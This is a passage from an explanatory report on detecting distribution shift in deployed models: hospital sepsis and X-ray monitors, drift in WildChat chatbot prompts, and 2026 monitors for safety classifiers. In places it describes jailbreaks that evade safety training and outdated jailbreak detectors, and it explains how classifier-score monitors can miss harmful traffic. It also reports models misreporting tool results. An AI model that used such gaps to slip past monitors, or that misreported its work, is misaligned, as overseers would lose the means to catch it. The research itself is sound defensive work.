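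A simple chart of these figures would have shown the change early. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It passed 10% one week after the week of the first case, a week before the number of alerts left its earlier range. These figures are pooled across hospitals. A single hospital's figures are noisier, and the change varied more among the smaller hospitals.

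### Michigan turns the alerts off

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. This was between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describe the alerts as spurious and attribute them to a change in patients, as the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They report that the hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of them chairs, took the model out of use.

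This was concept shift, which input monitoring alone can miss. But the mix of patients changed at the same time, and the large number of alerts made the problem visible.

Whether the alerts really were spurious is less certain than the letter suggests. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so a model that rated more patients as being in danger may have been right about many of them. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. An alert could therefore be right about the danger and still prompt the wrong treatment. (The two publications are not independent, as Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author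 of both.)

A rough calculation favours the letter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the rest, which comes to six false alerts for every true one. If a share *s* of patients have sepsis, a model like this flags

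0.62*s* + 0.124(1 − *s*) = 0.124 + 0.496*s*

of all patients, or 14% at *s* = 3.3%. To flag twice as many with the same two error rates, it would need *s* to reach about 32%. An increase in true sepsis is therefore an unlikely explanation for a doubling of alerts. It is much more likely that patients without sepsis triggered alerts more often, partly because the cancelled surgical patients had been the easy ones to clear. The evaluation was of a different set of patients and possibly a different model, so this supports the letter's reading without proving it.

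### What switching off costs

A model that raises too many false alerts may still catch patients whom busy staff would miss. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pools 18 studies that recorded deaths. Patients' risk of dying was 19% lower where hospitals had introduced a sepsis alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). At the 14% death rate in those studies, that reduction would mean about 27 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If the alerts had a similar effect in Michigan in April 2020, turning them off would have put patients' lives at risk.

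The pooled figure probably doesn't carry over to Epic's alerts. It is an association, and hospitals that introduce alerts may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. It also describes alert systems in general, while Epic's was a weak one. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites an outside validation in which the model had an AUROC of only 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Leaving the alerts on can also do harm. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) gives evidence that staff respond to fewer alerts as they repeat, so too many false alerts can lead staff to miss true ones.

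Instead of switching a model off, a hospital can raise the alert threshold, which reduces the number of alerts but misses more cases. It can also hide the alerts and keep computing scores in the background, then check them later against diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this when a hospital introduces a model into a new clinical setting, which a hospital full of COVID-19 patients arguably was. For sudden events like the pandemic, they list temporary deactivation and retraining as remedies, with the choice depending on the cause of the problem. Retraining takes time, and for some products it also falls under rules on planned model changes set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices.

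Pausing the alerts looks reasonable because the model was weak, the nurses were overloaded, and staff could still look for sepsis as they had before the software existed. But neither publication reports how patients with sepsis fared while the alerts were off, so this judgment isn't based on patient outcomes.

### Drift detectors on chest X-rays

At Michigan, people noticed the shift through its effect on their work. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) later examined whether a statistical test could have found such a shift in the inputs. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The model they monitored was a neural network that estimated whether each of 14 conditions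 was present. They got the correct answers by running a language-processing program on the radiologists' reports.

The detectors followed *Failing Loudly*. One used an autoencoder to reduce each image to 512 numbers, another used the network's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three applied the MMD test and raised an alarm at *p* < 0.05.

To study the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from another after a 30-day gap, and moved both windows forward through time. When too few patients came in for X-rays, they widened the window until it held 500 images, as a real monitor would have to. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, some of which was inevitable with windows of a month or more. A monthly test at this threshold would raise a false alarm about once every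 20 months.

Over the same months, the network's average AUROC across the 14 conditions barely changed. A hospital that tracked only this figure would have missed the shift in its patients.

### How many images a detector needs

Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing part of the live sample with images from one group of patients. With 500 images in each sample, the combined detector never came close to raising an alarm, even when images of men replaced half of the live sample. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm once they had replaced 40%. If half of the patients were men to begin with, that would raise the share of men to 70%, a change most hospitals would notice without software. Samples of 500 images were enough to detect the COVID-19 shift, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than a large change in the balance of the sexes would.

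Trillium had 239,235 usable images over five years, or about 4,000 a month. A monitor that needs 4,000 images for each drift check could run once a month there, but it might run only once or twice a year at a small hospital.

Sensitivity also depended on which group grew. The detector registered a shift when Kore and colleagues replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, which would raise that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which would raise the share from 62% to about 73%. They suspected that growth in rare groups is easier to detect, but their results for inpatients and outpatients did not fit, and they could not explain the differences. They see this as a possible source of unfairness, since a hospital could learn of changes affecting some groups of patients later than changes affecting others.

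### Why the accuracy figure stayed level

Averaging can hide a large drop in performance on one condition. If the network's AUROC fell by 0.14 for one condition alone, the average over 14 conditions would fall by only 0.01. Kore and colleagues found that scores for separate conditions were more sensitive than the averages, but these scores were noisy and gave staff many more numbers to follow.

AUROC also depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every patient's score rose by the same amount, a sepsis model could double its alerts with no change in its AUROC, because more patients would cross the alert threshold while their order stayed the same.

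The answers used to check a model may also be wrong. Kore and colleagues took theirs from written reports, and the program that reads the reports can become less accurate when the patients or the radiologists' phrasing change. Having experts label a sample by hand avoids that problem, but the sample may contain the wrong mix of cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a false alert rate of up to 10% and checks 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its patients. If the model wrongly flags 8% of the men and 20% of the women, the check gives a rate of 9.2%. If the patients became 90% women, the true rate would be 18.8%, but the monthly check would still give 9.2%. A drift alarm would alert the hospital that its sample needs to change.

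The remaining possibility is that the shift did little harm. COVID-19 was not among the 14 conditions, but its typical X-ray shows patches of cloudy lung that radiologists already had names for. The network could probably still detect those patches, whatever their cause. Kore and colleagues do not claim that drift implies harm. They want an alarm to trigger a new evaluation, and they concede that where correct answers are reliable and arrive promptly, a drift detector improves understanding but does not add safety.

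Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show that a monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless change. A classifier's last layer combines its internal numbers into outputs, and some changes to those numbers cancel out. If an output depends on *a* + *b*, for example, raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1 leaves it unchanged. The researchers made changes of this kind inside two public X-ray classifiers. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, although every output stayed the same, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

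That seems to favour monitoring the outputs, and changes in the average output probability best predicted how much the classifiers' probability estimates would worsen. But a signal from the classifiers' internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC, so a hospital has to decide which kind of error it cares about before it chooses a detector. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, and the evidence concerns monitoring methods more than clinical practice.

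### What made this easier than a chatbot

Michigan's model performed a single task, and staff could judge its behaviour by counting alerts. A chatbot provider has no comparable measure, because its model answers questions on every subject and most answers look equally normal to an observer.

The hospitals also had records about their patients, so Kore and colleagues could sort X-rays by age, sex, hospital site and intensive care status. A chatbot provider usually has to guess from the text whether a user is a nurse, a novelist or a child. Hospitals also tend to learn the correct answer eventually, from a radiologist's report or a diagnosis at discharge, whereas many chatbot answers are never confirmed or corrected.

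The hospital also had a committee with the power to turn the model off. The committee's decision affected one task in one organisation, where people could take over the work. By contrast, a provider that shut down a chatbot over a problem with medical questions would also cut off everyone using it to write code.

Despite these advantages, Michigan needed three to four weeks and a run of complaints from nurses. Slower drift may not produce complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. On average, false alarms rose by less than one per 100 patients each year.

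### How many hospitals monitor, and what they find

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, gives the best national figures. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", even though the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives 58.1%, but it uses the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

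These percentages probably overstate how much hospitals monitor for drift. About half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practice. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), each hospital reported what proportion of its predictive AI it had evaluated through "postimplementation monitoring" with local data. The survey had no question about drift. A daily test of the inputs would count as monitoring, but a single check of the error rate might also count.

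Few published studies evaluate hospital AI tools after clinical deployment. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) found that only 2 of the 20 studies it reviewed had done so.

Findings on drift in deployed medical models vary. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationally at the Veterans Health Administration, the hospital system for former US soldiers. The model's false positives increased over time, and a smaller share of its positive results were correct. The paper also cites a kidney injury model that drifted unevenly and improved when its developers updated it. The AUROC of a COVID-19 diagnostic model described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) stayed at about 0.70 for 19 weeks after deployment, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. In interviews for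 *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), people working with clinical AI commonly described drift problems, including a model that did well on one group of patients and failed on others.

In November 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that runs a reporting network for problems with medical devices, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of tracking AI devices in everyday hospital use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to settle before they introduce a tool who can override it on the spot, who can suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to bring back. Michigan had a committee that could suspend its sepsis model, but neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study reports what evidence the hospital would have used to decide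 to switch it on again.

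## WildChat prompts over a year: how far real chatbot prompts move

Chatbot providers keep their users' conversations private, so outside researchers rarely see how prompts change. The main public exception is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. The researchers gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Each chat has a timestamp, an approximate location and a scrambled IP address, which serves as a rough stand-in for the user.

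Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to measure how far prompts move and how much this hurts a model trained on the old ones. They call their method LENS. They dropped chats labelled as toxic, kept the first prompt and first answer from 479,000 English conversations, and built 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts from a different setting:

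- **Time (64 pairings).** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal batches, which they call months, and paired training data up to one month with test prompts from a later one.
- **User groups (56).** They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. Eight groups had enough data.
- **Places (72).** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

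### Measuring the distance with MAUVE

Their main measure of drift was MAUVE, which *MAUVE* (2021) introduced for comparing machine-written text with human writing. It converts each prompt to an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar prompts. Let *P* be the share of training prompts in each cluster and *Q* the share of test prompts. The standard way to compare two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match:

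KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

This becomes infinite if a cluster contains training prompts but no test prompts. MAUVE avoids the problem by comparing both lists with blends of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, for every λ between 0 and 1. Each blend gives one point on a graph, with coordinates

exp(−*c* × KL(*Q*‖*R*)) and exp(−*c* × KL(*P*‖*R*))

where *c* is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 when the lists are identical and close to 0 when they have no clusters in common, so a lower score means more drift.

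An example with only two clusters illustrates the scale. MAUVE would be about 0.56 if the split between them went from 75:25 to 25:75, and about 0.03 if it went from 95:5 to 5:95.

Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 prompts from each side and found an average of 0.54 across time, 0.61 across user groups and 0.05 across places. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, so sampling noise explains very little of the drift. Other measures gave a weaker signal. Perplexity, which here reflects how poorly a model trained on the earlier prompts predicts the test prompts, was barely higher across time than for random samples and slightly lower across user groups.

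The figure for places is so extreme that it deserves some suspicion. The examples from Massachusetts include a story request about a character in the television series *Z Nation*, and those from Pennsylvania include two scripts about American college football. One of the Paris prompts is in French, though the data was supposed to be English only. A few prolific users may account for much of a region's sample, in which case the score partly measures their habits. The score also compares places, so it is more relevant to a launch in a new country than to gradual change among existing users.

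### What the 73% and 88% loss rates mean

To measure the effect on answers, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. They fine-tuned each on 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each pairing of old and new settings, they compared a model trained on the old setting with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data that included the new setting but not the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

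The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the oracle won.

| What differs | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The 73% in the paper's abstract is the average of the three loss rates. The 88% is the rate for places, and the introduction also gives 88% for user groups. Both figures measure how often a model's answers lost to the oracle's, not how far accuracy fell. A model that answered every prompt acceptably could still lose 88% of the comparisons if the oracle's answers were usually a little better.

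The effect of time is much smaller than the abstract suggests. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is only slightly worse than if time had no effect. The effect was larger over longer gaps between training and testing. One model trained on data up to month 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of its comparisons and won 30%.

Even that effect may not be due to prompts alone. Zhao and colleagues took their GPT-4 chatbot offline from July to October 2023 to save money. From January 2024, it handled more conversations than their GPT-3.5 chatbot. An oracle trained on later months could therefore have learned from better answers as well as newer prompts.

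The results for user groups and places are strangely one-sided. Near-identical prompts are a more likely cause than better answers in one group, which can't explain why the models trained on California's and Tokyo's data each beat the other on prompts from their own region. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they also found that heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle may have trained on prompts almost the same as those in its test. This would affect the time pairings less, since the oracle's training data there overlaps with the older model's. The study also lacks a control comparing two models trained on random samples, which would have shown what loss rate to expect without drift.

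### How well drift predicted the loss

Seegmiller and Preum describe drift and loss as correlated but give no coefficient. Across time, both grew as the gap between training and testing widened. Across places, the closest pair did somewhat better than the rest, with the Tokyo model losing 77% of its comparisons on California's prompts, against an average of 88%.

When different axes are compared, the amount of drift no longer predicts the loss rate. User groups drifted the least of the three but lost almost as often as places, which drifted by far the most. The Tokyo–California pairing had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but its loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% for time. An operator who measured 0.54 on live traffic could conclude that the prompts had changed a lot, but would need graded answers, or a monitor that estimates harm directly, to find out how much worse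 the answers had become.

### Drift in other traffic

WildChat's users are unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger version of the collection with Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations from April to September 2024. They found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains many automated prompts that follow a template.

Copilot's traffic also changed quickly. In six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. In WildChat, lookups also fell and writing rose, but research fell by half. Since even the direction of drift can differ between two general-purpose chatbots over overlapping periods, one product's history is a poor guide to how another's traffic will change.

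Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users individually and found that they hardly changed their habits. Most of the drift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. This suggests operators should track newcomers separately, because a reference distribution built from established users can look stable while the overall traffic changes.

Larger datasets rarely include the prompts. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. They saw only metadata, plus topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts, which is not enough to calculate a MAUVE score. The labels are consistent only from May 2025.

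### Does this carry over to safety?

The LENS experiments measured how helpful another model judged the answers to be. Doubling the size of the trained model from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not reduce the loss rate, but leading chatbots are far larger and learn from much broader data than one website's chats. Seegmiller and Preum also removed toxic chats, which excluded the prompts most relevant to safety. In the full collection, at least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbots' replies. The flagged share of replies dropped sharply after June 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an OpenAI model update, so that update probably affected harmful output more than any change in prompts did.

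The best evidence on harm under natural drift comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They forecast misbehaviour using recent ChatGPT conversations, then repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The forecasts from the older prompts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, only about 1.4 times the 1.75 for recent traffic. This suggests that prompts can change a lot without a large change in harm.

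Some predictions were much less accurate than the average, however. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion analysis that covered more models, found that 95% of WildChat's predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and multi-step tasks, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. WildChat has few such conversations. Its old prompts predicted misbehaviour tolerably well in ordinary chat, but badly where people had started using the product in a new way.

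Harm rates can also change quickly while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. They caution that OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during those weeks, so users may not account for all of the variation. They now think forecasts should use the most recent traffic available. However recent the traffic, the forecasts can't cover very rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

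Drift matters more when it moves traffic towards riskier subjects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 by the risk that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If 5% of all conversations switched from software to relationships, and the rate within each subject stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points, which is at least 350,000 more risky conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million.

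Gaps in safety training have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models on three safety benchmarks whose prompts differed from those in training. Before the paper's improvements were applied, the models responded harmfully to 29.7% of prompts in harm categories that were rare in the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. The test used prepared sets of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often real users cause such a shift.

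Evidence on refusals has the same weakness. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measured how often models answered harmless requests that sound risky, first on a fixed set and then on newly generated prompts. Claude 3.5 answered 67.2% of the first set and 67.8% of the second, while GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth among the models tested. Some models' refusals evidently depend more on the choice of prompts than others' do, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a year of ordinary traffic.

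The safeguards around a model can become outdated too, including detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. People deliberately change these prompts to find ones that work, so OpenAI's fairly reassuring results for ordinary chats are a poor guide to jailbreaks.

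## Two 2026 monitors that try to separate harmful drift from harmless drift

In the LENS experiments, the distance between old and new prompts poorly predicted how much worse the answers became. An operator who wants an alarm only for harmful drift therefore has to estimate errors, which normally means paying people to check outputs. Two monitors from 2026 try to reduce this work. One tracks the scores a safety classifier already produces and needs no labels. The other combines a few human labels with many from a language model.

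### Tracking errors instead of inputs

Both monitors are easier to judge by comparison with an older method. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed tracking a model's risk (its average loss) rather than its inputs. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the risk is the error rate.

Their monitor starts from a sample of labelled reference data and updates its estimate whenever a correct label for a live input arrives. It raises an alarm at the first time *t* when

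*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε

Here *U*₀ is an upper confidence bound on the reference risk, *L*ₜ is a lower confidence bound on the average live risk so far, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. Suppose a model gets 8% of its reference examples wrong and the upper bound is 10.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm threshold is 15.5%. If the live error rate is 25%, the alarm goes off once there are enough labels to bring the lower bound above 15.5%.

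Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, so the operator can check after every label and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit δ. False alarms include alarms over drift that keeps the risk within the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't depend on the type of drift. Because the monitor uses correct labels, it can also detect concept shift.

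They tested the method on a network trained on clean handwritten digits. Blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them and shifting them sideways all visibly changed the images, but only the shift, arguably the mildest change to a human eye, consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger the alarm. A monitor that checked only the inputs could not have ranked the three changes by harm.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related detector with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk. The idea is also available in the open-source software MAPIE, whose *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* gives the main limitation as the need for at least some labelled live data. For a safety classifier, a model that scores text for harmful content, someone has to read a sample of prompts and decide which are harmful.

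### Watching a safety classifier's scores

A provider that runs a safety classifier on every prompt already has a stream of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether changes in these scores could reveal drift. The monitor compared a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference window, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap from the "Failing Loudly" experiments.

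Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from a different collection. Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, with two window sizes and 20 random orderings, for a total of 800 runs. Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong fine-tuned. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each, and took the 97th percentile of those gaps.

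The table shows the average number of prompts between the change and the alarm.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful passages in long harmless texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
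| Prompts with computer-optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Leong counted a run as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm in every run, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms. In 68 runs it raised an alarm before the change, and in 45 it raised one on the unchanged stream, with 7 runs counted in both groups.

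The delay was short largely because the change was abrupt, with every prompt after the 500th coming from the new collection. After 40 of these prompts, new material filled 40% of the window. Real drift usually affects a much smaller share of traffic. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the KS monitor detected new prompts at least 80% of the time only when they made up about 20% or more of the stream. A running total of the kind used in industrial quality control detected a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

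The share of unchanged 500-prompt streams that set off a false alarm ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even the lowest rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day unless the operator sampled the traffic or raised the threshold. The reported rates may be too low, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the threshold and to test it.

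### What set off the alarms

Leong warns that these results do not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm by scoring the new prompts high.

A simplified calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose harmful prompts go from none of the traffic to a share *h*, the classifier gives high scores to a fraction *c* of them, and the ones it misses score the same as harmless prompts. The KS gap is then about

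*h* × *c*

The more harmful prompts the classifier misses, the less likely the monitor is to raise an alarm. If all the new prompts are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, the gap is 0.95. If it catches 20%, the gap is 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.29 that Leong used in one test with DeBERTa. The monitor also can't separate the share of prompts that are harmful from the share of those that the classifier catches. A gap of 0.38 could mean that 40% of prompts are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, or that 76% are harmful and it catches half.

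Faults in the test data add to the doubt. The long texts ran from 2,152 to 6,098 characters, but the test software cut each one off after 1,000. In 200 of the 300 texts, the harmful passage came after the cutoff, so the classifiers received only harmless text. Leong concludes that these runs measure detection of the surrounding text. About 14–20% of the reworded prompts were refusals, because GPT-4o had declined to reword the original.

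The most direct test of harmless drift used only harmless prompts. Leong mixed general instructions, conversations, code requests and creative writing, and ran the monitor on DeBERTa's scores. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. This is probably the most useful result for an operator, because it shows that a monitor calibrated on tidy test prompts can fail on ordinary traffic and that recalibration can fix this. The mixture was also milder than real traffic would be, because DeBERTa had rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe and Leong removed such prompts before the test.

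The running total may not work well on mixed traffic either. Its false alarm rate reached 100% in one run but barely changed in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a system could adjust the classifier's decisions after an alarm without new labels. The method, conformal prediction, replaces a single verdict with a set of labels, which can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. The system uses labelled reference prompts to choose a threshold at which the set contains the correct label 90% of the time, a percentage called the coverage. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains.

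Coverage can fall when the prompts change. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the reference prompts that most resemble the new traffic:

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

If long prompts become three times as common, each long reference prompt counts three times when the system recalculates the threshold. To estimate these ratios, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new prompts, a prompt with a 75% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

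The reweighting failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and with only a few hundred prompts, the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It gave every reference prompt a probability close to zero of being new. All 300 reference prompts therefore received the minimum weight Leong had set, 0.1, which had the same effect as not reweighting them. The software gave no warning.

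On the reworded prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. For DeBERTa, where the weights did not collapse, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

A control without drift supports this explanation for Text-Moderation. When Leong split the same harmless traffic at random into "old" and "new", the simple classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53, close to guessing. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers prevented the collapse. On the jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

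All the reference prompts in this part of the study were harmless, and Leong labelled all the new ones harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones, even with smaller embeddings. The method assumes covariate shift, but here the mix of labels changed as well. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, so some of the recovered coverage may have come from prediction sets that contained both labels.

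The coverage figures offer some evidence on the question that the detection test left open. Leong reports both coverage and detection delay for 12 combinations of classifier and new prompts. The two with the lowest coverage, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on reworded prompts, also had the longest delays. This fits the calculation above, since the monitor was slowest where the classifiers were worst at recognising the new prompts. The refusals among those prompts make the comparison less clear, but an operator should not take a late or missing alarm as a sign that the classifier is working well on the new prompts.

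### Combining human and model labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, kept Podkopaev and Ramdas's focus on risk but tried to use fewer human labels. A second model, the labelling model, labels inputs that no person has checked, and they used a small human-labelled sample to correct its mistakes.

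Let ℓ be the monitored model's loss on an input according to a human label, and ℓ̃ its loss according to the labelling model. Averaging ℓ̃ over a large sample is cheap, but the result is biased if the labelling model is too lenient or too strict. The human-labelled inputs reveal that bias, because the labelling model can label them too. This gives the estimate

*R̂* = average of ℓ̃ over the inputs without human labels + average of (ℓ − ℓ̃) over the inputs with human labels

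If both samples are drawn at random from the same traffic, the average of ℓ̃ is the same in both, apart from chance. One average is added and the other subtracted, so they cancel and leave the true risk, however bad the labelling model is.

For example, suppose a labelling model marks 8% of 1,000 chatbot answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 15 wrong, of which the labelling model catches 9 and raises no false objections. The estimate is

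0.08 + (0.15 − 0.09) = 0.14

Human labels alone would give 15%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, roughly what 200 human labels alone would give. The combined estimate is more precise because of the second term: the difference between two labels that usually agree varies less than the human label does.

A poor labelling model adds noise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both averages of ℓ̃ by a factor η. At η = 1 the estimate is the one above, and at η = 0 it uses human labels alone. The factor that minimises the variance is

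η = Cov(ℓ, ℓ̃) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(ℓ̃)]

where *n* is the number of inputs with human labels and *N* the number without. It is large when the two losses rise and fall together, and zero when they are unrelated. The monitor estimates η from earlier data only, because choosing it with the current labels could bias the result.

The alarm rule is the same as before, *L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε, with bounds calculated from the combined estimates. The chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm while the average live risk stays within the tolerance is at most δ. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 25% in most experiments, which is high, though it covers the whole life of the monitor. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect a harmful change by any particular date.

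### The language-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from public benchmarks on subjects including medicine and common sense. From step 200, they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered them wrongly. Each step included one question with its correct answer, which stood in for a human label, and 15 questions for the labelling model to label.

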